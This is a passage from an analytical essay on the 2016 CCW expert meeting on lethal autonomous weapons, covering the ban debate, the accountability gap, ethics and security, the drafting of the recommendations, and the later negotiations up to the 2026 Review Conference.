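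Algeria wanted a treaty banning acquiring, designing, developing, testing, deploying, transferring or using LAWS. Mexico also wanted a binding treaty, but said that states need not negotiate it in the CCW, where any party could block it. Cuba distinguished LAWS from semi-autonomous weapons, which it thought should be regulated but not necessarily banned.

The best legal case for a ban is that the existing rules assume a person is making the decisions. Norway, which was not on the list, said that many core rules of IHL "presume presence of human judgment". Thomas Nash of Article 36 argued that the law addresses people who make decisions about individual attacks, and that if machines take over, the law "no longer works in the same way". On this view, whether a machine complies with IHL is the wrong question, because complying involves human judgment. Another argument for a ban is that states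 find it easier to give up a weapon before they have paid for it and planned around it, as Costa Rica implied when it cited the ban on blinding lasers.

Opponents replied that the proper comparison is with human soldiers, who also make mistakes and commit war crimes. France would not rule out that autonomous systems might sometimes respect IHL better than people do, and Israel and the United States made similar claims. The lawyer Marco Sassòli had said at the 2014 meeting that a machine should be able to recognise a wounded fighter "not like God would do, but like a human being would". The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, added in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) that it made little sense to ban weapons because of current technology's limits, since technology improves. If a future machine harmed fewer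 civilians than soldiers would, a ban could lead to more deaths.

*Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*, which sides with opponents of a ban, concedes that neither camp could prove how weapons that did not yet exist would perform. Without such proof, supporters of a ban wanted to prohibit the weapons before anyone relied on them, while opponents wanted each government to judge each weapon when it appeared.

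States opposed a ban for different reasons. The United Kingdom saw no need for a pre-emptive ban as long as states made sure that weapons "can be used lawfully" before approving them. Australia, the Netherlands and Turkey thought existing IHL sufficient. France and Italy called a ban premature, Canada did not think it the best approach "now", and Israel preferred to go "step-by-step". A state that considers a ban premature has more reason to change its mind later than one that considers existing law sufficient.

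France, like the United Kingdom, doubted that fully autonomous weapons would ever exist. It also used this doubt to argue that states could be trusted not to use a weapon that was "militarily useless". This weakens the case against a ban, because states would lose very little by giving up a useless weapon. A better argument for France would be that a carelessly drafted ban could also cover useful weapons, which is an argument about definitions.

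### Who would answer for a violation

Norway raised the possibility of an accountability gap. To convict someone of a war crime, a court usually has to show knowledge or intent. As the ICRC's paper explains, a programmer may not know where the armed forces will use the weapon, and a commander may not foresee which target it will select. Liability would still be clear for a programmer who designs a weapon to commit war crimes, or a commander who sends an anti-personnel weapon into a populated area knowing that it cannot recognise civilians. It is harder to establish when a careful commander uses a well-tested weapon that unexpectedly kills civilians.

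Neha Jain of the University of Minnesota discussed whether command responsibility, recklessness and negligence could cover such cases, and Roberta Arnold, a former legal adviser on the laws of armed conflict, discussed criminal responsibility for breaches involving LAWS. Jain also questioned whether unpredictability was unique to machines, saying that "every human is a wild card, and we accept it" each time a soldier goes into battle. The comparison is fair for risk but not for accountability, because a court can try a soldier but not a machine.

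Robin Geiss of the University of Glasgow gave the fullest answer to the gap, relying mainly on state responsibility. A state that gains the strategic benefits of autonomous weapons should answer for them when the risks materialise, according to the University of Glasgow School of Law's *UN Meeting of Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in Geneva* (2016). It could be responsible both for a wrongful attack and for failing to reduce the risk before deployment. Geiss based such duties on the Geneva Conventions, which require states to ensure respect for the laws of war, and urged governments to spell out what the duties involve. The ICRC likewise said that a state would be responsible if it used an autonomous weapon without adequate testing or review.

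Geiss saw no need to invent a legal status for robots, but accepted that individual criminal guilt posed greater conceptual difficulties. State responsibility can lead to reparations but not to a conviction, so people who want someone to stand trial may still see a gap. Geiss also did not think that solving the accountability problem made full autonomy acceptable. Three days after the meeting, Geiss said at NATO headquarters that a human being must always control decisions over life and death.

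By Just Security's count, ten states called for a clear accountability framework, but most used the word "accountability" without explaining it. The United Kingdom was more specific, saying that responsibility lies with the human operator and "flows up the chain of command".

### Human rights and ethics

On Thursday morning Heyns said that states should ban autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, going further than his 2013 call for national moratoria. He objected that such weapons reduce people to objects, which would violate their dignity even if the attack were accurate and otherwise lawful. Costa Rica argued that machines are amoral and do not die, so they should not decide whether people die.

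*Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy*, whose author judges actions by their consequences, calls this position a belief without reason. It asks whether an indiscriminate bombardment by humans would really violate dignity less than a precise strike by a LAWS that killed fewer civilians. That is a hard question for anyone who treats dignity as an absolute. But the choice would often be between a precise strike that a person decided on and an equally precise one that nobody decided on, and the objection still holds in that case.

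Eliav Lieblich, an Israeli law professor, focused on the need to "exercise discretion". The rule of proportionality shows the difficulty because it requires someone to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage without a formula. Pablo Kalmanovitz, from Colombia, argued that the "tremendous, unforeseeable" risks might make a pre-emptive ban the "morally decent" course.

Ireland and India raised the Martens clause, which dates from 1899. Under it, the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience still protect people in cases that treaties don't cover. The clause gives ethical objections some legal basis, though states disagree about what public conscience demands. A review limited to the established rules of IHL could omit these objections, as well as the human rights questions that would arise if police used the weapons.

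### The security sessions

Lieblich also warned that autonomous weapons could make governments more willing to go to war, because they would expect fewer casualties on their own side. Afghanistan and Pakistan shared this concern. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* treats it as unproven, since war would still carry economic and strategic risks.

Thursday afternoon's speakers mostly emphasised the dangers. Vadim Kozyulin of the PIR Center in Moscow predicted arms races and higher military spending, and said the weapons could fail because of lost communications, jamming, interception, design faults or hacking. Kozyulin called them more dangerous than nuclear weapons because they could carry conventional, chemical or nuclear munitions. Denise Garcia of Northeastern University feared that they would spread, weaken restraint in the use of force and erode the protection of civilians. Jayantha Dhanapala,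 the president of the Pugwash Conferences, a scientists' disarmament organisation, drew on past prohibitions to argue that a ban could prevent an arms race. Eneken Tikk-Ringas of the International Institute for Strategic Studies spoke about the advantages states might expect, and described advanced capabilities as "an important element of military deterrence".

The speed of LAWS might deter an attacker, but it could also make a crisis harder to stop. India saw a "high predisposition towards escalation" if evenly matched opponents used LAWS against each other. Paul Scharre of CNAS recalled a 1983 incident in which the Soviet warning system wrongly reported five incoming American missiles and human judgment prevented an escalation. Two autonomous systems reacting to each other might leave no time for such judgment. *Autonomous Weapon Diplomacy* criticizes the broader warnings about arms races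 and the threshold for war because they came without a precise scenario and would apply to many weapons. This criticism is less convincing against Scharre's argument, which identifies how a crisis could escalate if nobody questioned a false alarm.

On Friday morning the speakers discussed how far the weapons might spread. Collin Koh, who studied naval forces in the Asia-Pacific, thought most countries could not afford them. John Borrie of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research worried about accidents and about armed groups obtaining them. Both could be right, since a group that could never afford an autonomous warship might obtain a small armed drone. Jai Galliott, who was more favourable to the weapons than Friday's other speakers, wanted armed forces to use them "carefully", with a mechanism for holding designers and engineers to account. China asked how that mechanism would work if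 a system was faulty.

Far fewer governments spoke about security than about weapons reviews. Wareham counts 22 states in the discussion of weapons reviews but names only 21. UNOG's log lists 18 speaking on Wednesday morning, so Iraq, Israel and Russia probably spoke that afternoon. Wareham counts two states in Thursday's security session and three in Friday's. China spoke in both, so only Canada, China, India and Pakistan took part. Her lists for the two sessions do not include the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France or Israel.

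This may be partly because, under the programme, states were asked to present their review procedures but were given no comparable task on security. Governments may also have been reluctant to discuss in public what they hoped to gain from such weapons. Pakistan asked whether the CCW was giving security enough attention and whether the UN General Assembly or the Conference on Disarmament could help. China had argued that a focus on IHL was not enough, because LAWS could also be used with nuclear weapons.

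Altmann and Sauer wrote in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) that the weapons' effect on peace and stability had still received little systematic attention after the meeting. They argued that the weapons were bound to cause an arms race and make crises more dangerous. Altmann, a physicist, repeated the complaint about the lack of attention in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum Thema „Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems“* (2019), a written statement to a subcommittee of the German parliament.

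## The recommendations: drafting, content and adoption

While delegates debated reviews, bans and security in plenary, they also negotiated in private over what to recommend to the Review Conference. On Monday Biontino promised to share a draft early in the week and then hold consultations open to any delegation. He circulated the first version on Tuesday.

### Four drafts

The three rounds of consultations took place on Wednesday evening and during the lunch breaks on Thursday and Friday. They lasted more than four hours in total, according to Wareham, who calls the negotiations intense. Because the talks were off the record, it is mostly unclear which government asked for which change. Campaigners could attend, unlike in November, and Wareham spoke in the first round. She asked states to "retain" clear language on human control, which suggests that the draft then contained some. The final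 text uses "human involvement" instead.

On Friday morning the friends of the chair summed up their sessions, and the meeting then broke for bilateral talks on the draft. Wareham writes that the break lasted until 5 p.m., but UNOG's recording of the closing session starts at 4:11 p.m. Biontino presented a 16-page draft of his own report, based on his daily oral summaries, and China, India, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom commented on it. He needed their approval for the recommendations, which were by then in their fourth draft, but not for the report.

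China said it was not satisfied with this version but could live with it. India was "willing to live with" a reference to weapons reviews if the words "in the context of LAWS" followed it, and the meeting agreed to add them. India has not joined Additional Protocol I, which contains the formal duty to review new weapons. Without the added words, other governments might have cited the text as an agreement about reviews of all weapons. The United States had proposed a guide to best practices that would cover much more than LAWS. Cuba supported India and accepted the draft as a compromise.

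Russia had the strongest reservations. It called the recommendations "informal" and said that they would "not prejudge the results to be achieved" in December. It considered more formal discussions "premature" because states still held "divergent and conflicting positions" on what the subject was and how far it extended. Russia therefore let the text pass but kept its freedom to oppose the main recommendation later. No party objected, so the text passed by consensus, as UNODA records.

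Biontino declared the decision adopted at about 5:50 p.m. Argentina then made its first statement of the week, warning that LAWS would seriously compromise key principles of IHL. In his closing remarks Biontino described "an interesting journey with ups and downs" and said that states could "now concentrate on substance".

### What the text committed states to

The central recommendation was that the Review Conference "may decide to establish" an open-ended Group of Governmental Experts. The conference already had the power to do this, and the wording did not oblige it to. The recommendation mattered politically because France, the United Kingdom and the United States, which had thought such a group premature in November, did not block it in April.

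"Open-ended" refers to who may take part, not how long the group lasts. Wareham explains that the CCW had used such groups for two decades, on landmines, explosive remnants of war and cluster munitions. NGOs and any interested state could attend, whether or not the state had joined the treaty. The UN would translate the key documents into its official languages, which matters to small delegations that cannot easily work in English.

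The group was to "explore and agree on possible recommendations on options" for dealing with LAWS. The options could include a treaty, a political declaration, a guide to weapons reviews or no new measure. For a treaty, the group would have to recommend that option by consensus, and the parties would then have to agree, also by consensus, to negotiate and later to adopt a text. A new protocol would take effect six months after twenty states had consented to it, under a rule cited in the United Nations document on the Review Conference.

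The group was to begin by identifying the "characteristics" of LAWS and developing a "working definition". States could agree that learning or free movement is a characteristic of some LAWS without agreeing that a weapon must have it to count as one, but a working definition would have to specify, at least provisionally, which characteristics a weapon must have. The group was also to consider how relevant rules of international law applied and how states could comply with them. According to the Arms Control Association, the parties would receive a progress report on this technical work at their annual meeting in late 2017.

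Wareham lists seven further topics:

- whether LAWS could comply with IHL
- ethics and morality
- stability, both regional and global
- whether states would go to war more readily
- arms races
- the spread of the weapons, including to armed groups
- risks from "cyber operations"

Five of the seven topics concern security, although only four governments had spoken in the discussions after the security presentations. Governments may have found it easier to list these topics than to take positions on them. The list also did not rank the topics by importance or specify what the group should produce on each.

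Another clause called LAWS one of the CCW's "priorities" but said that the work should continue "while not prejudging discussions in other fora". This wording suited Mexico, which did not insist on negotiating a ban in the CCW, and states that wanted the Human Rights Council to stay involved. It also did not require states opposed to discussions elsewhere to endorse them.

The drafters did not settle how long the group should meet. A proposal for about six weeks in total over 2017 and 2018 had wide support, but the final text provides only for an "appropriate period of time". A footnote left the length to consultations before the Review Conference.

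### "Appropriate human involvement"

The recommendations stress the "critical importance" of views on "appropriate human involvement" in the use of lethal force and on "the issue of delegation". Biontino called this a "rapprochement" between meaningful human control and the American standard of appropriate human judgment. Wareham calls the phrase awkward.

The phrase "appropriate human involvement" takes "appropriate" from the American standard and replaces both "control" and "judgment" with a weaker noun. A person can be involved in an attack without controlling it. Whoever launches a Harpy, for example, is clearly involved, even if nobody knows which radar it will hit. Both sides could accept the wording without giving up their positions, because campaigners could argue that such involvement is not appropriate and the United States could reply that it depends on the circumstances.

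The sentence also gives importance to states' views on human involvement without committing states to keep humans involved. Biontino's opening remarks on Monday had gone further, but by Friday the text referred only to the "issue" of delegating the use of lethal force. The reference to lethal force is also narrow, since several delegations had questioned whether the definition should mention lethality.

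Still, the compromise let states put the human role on the future group's agenda without first choosing a standard. A dispute over that choice could have prevented any recommendation.

### Was the mandate too weak?

Acheson welcomed the move to a formal group but called the mandate "unambitious", because it reflected neither the pace of technological development nor the urgency of keeping weapons under meaningful human control. Wareham agreed that the group should aim to produce more than "options". She wrote that the Campaign would support further CCW talks, "but not at any cost".

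Her alternative was to take the subject outside the CCW, and there were precedents. After the CCW adopted a weak amended protocol on landmines in 1996, Canada began a separate process that led to the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty. Norway did the same for cluster munitions after the CCW's 2006 Review Conference failed to deal with them adequately, and a treaty followed in 2008. In both cases, states that wanted a ban could agree on one without the consent of those that did not.

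The argument for the April wording is that nothing much stronger would have passed. Minutes before the decision, Russia was calling even formal discussion premature, and China was unhappy with the text. A mandate to negotiate a ban would have needed the consent of both, and of the other military powers that did not support a ban. The meeting did not have to produce recommendations, so a state that disliked the draft could have refused to agree to it.

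This defence is convincing about a treaty but less so about the details. Wareham reports that in Monday's general debate most states explicitly supported a GGE and none spoke against it, so a firmer verb than "may", or a minimum number of weeks, might have been possible. The consultations were private, so it is difficult to know how hard anyone pushed for either.

### From April to the Review Conference

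The parties returned to the subject at a preparatory committee in Geneva from 31 August to 2 September. Reaching Critical Will called the widespread support for a GGE the highlight of the week, although the United States and Russia still had reservations. Human Rights Watch (2016) told the committee that it was "very pleased" with the April recommendations and considered the one on a GGE crucial. It wanted the work to end in a sixth CCW protocol banning the weapons.

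On 16 December the Fifth Review Conference adopted its final declaration by consensus. Decision 1 established an open-ended GGE, which was to meet for ten days in 2017 under Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India and report to that year's annual meeting. The decision required the group to work "adhering to the agreed recommendations" and to make its report consistent with them, but did not repeat the April text. The recommendations, including their vague parts, thus became the group's terms of reference, although Russia had called them informal in April.

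The declaration dealt with weapons reviews separately. The parties undertook to urge states that did not yet review new weapons to start doing so, and to support them. That passage covers all weapons, a scope that India had kept out of the LAWS recommendations.

*States to start formal talks on killer robots in 2017* (Article 36, 2016) described a possible shift towards concrete action, because earlier CCW expert groups had led to negotiations on binding protocols. *Formal talks should lead to killer robots ban* (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2016) treated the April list as the agenda for the coming year.

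### Why the group first met in November 2017

Decision 1 provided for two five-day sessions in 2017. The first would take place in April if states met all the financial conditions by 1 March, and otherwise from 21 to 25 August. The second would run from 13 to 17 November.

The conditions arose from how the CCW pays for its meetings. States share the estimated costs, and new UN accounting practices required the money to be available 90 days before a meeting opened, which meant late May for the August dates. Some states were behind with their contributions, and neither session took place. The group therefore first met on 13 November, nineteen months after the experts had recommended it, and had five days in 2017 instead of ten.

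At their annual meeting the following week, the parties gave the group ten days in 2018, again consistent with the April recommendations, according to the United Nations report on that year's work. This brought the total to fifteen days over the two years, compared with about thirty under the proposal that had wide support in April 2016.

### From options to an instrument

The group's first session produced agreement mainly on existing law. According to Digital Watch's *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems concludes first meeting*, the group concluded that IHL applies fully to all weapons, including LAWS, and that states remain responsible for the weapons they deploy. The group made less progress on a working definition. The United States' paper for the session, *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), proposed that the group identify characteristics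 rather than negotiate a definition, which was the harder task.

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons and that accountability cannot pass to machines. They also widened the group's mandate, asking it to clarify and develop aspects of a "normative and operational framework" for LAWS. This mandate went beyond exploring options but did not specify whether the framework would be binding. Biontino's practice of issuing a separate chair's text also continued. The United Nations' *Chair’s summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019) sets out points that were not yet ready for consensus.

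In 2023 the parties changed the group's mandate again, telling it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". From 2024 the group's Dutch chair developed these elements in a "rolling text", a draft he revised from session to session. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 states that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 states supported that view, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by Automated Decision Research, the Campaign's research arm.

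The group reached consensus on its text overnight in early September 2026. The Netherlands called it a significant breakthrough, according to The Hague Insider's *Consensus in Geneva* (2026). Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed 25 days of negotiations on a new protocol in 2027, according to Løvold's *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026). Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports that Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the relevant committee at the Seventh Review Conference, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. The total would be six weeks, as many states had wanted for the first GGE.

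The conference met in Geneva from 16 November and finished early on Saturday 21 November. A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold is sharply critical of the result and relies partly on delegates' accounts of the final talks, which were closed. On Friday afternoon the draft provided for negotiating a "framework protocol". Overnight this became a protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument without that presumption. At about 2:00 a.m. the draft still included the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 neither was in the draft.

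States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weakening to opposition from large arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel, and says the deal leaves open whether any measures will be legally binding. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. But the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni had presided, welcomed a mandate to begin drafting an instrument as a "significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026).

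The Swiss have a point if the comparison is with 2016, since the group is now supposed to draft an instrument, not just recommend options. But the new mandate leaves the instrument's legal status open, and any party can still block the text. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons will have to pursue rules outside the CCW, as Mexico suggested in April 2016 that they might.
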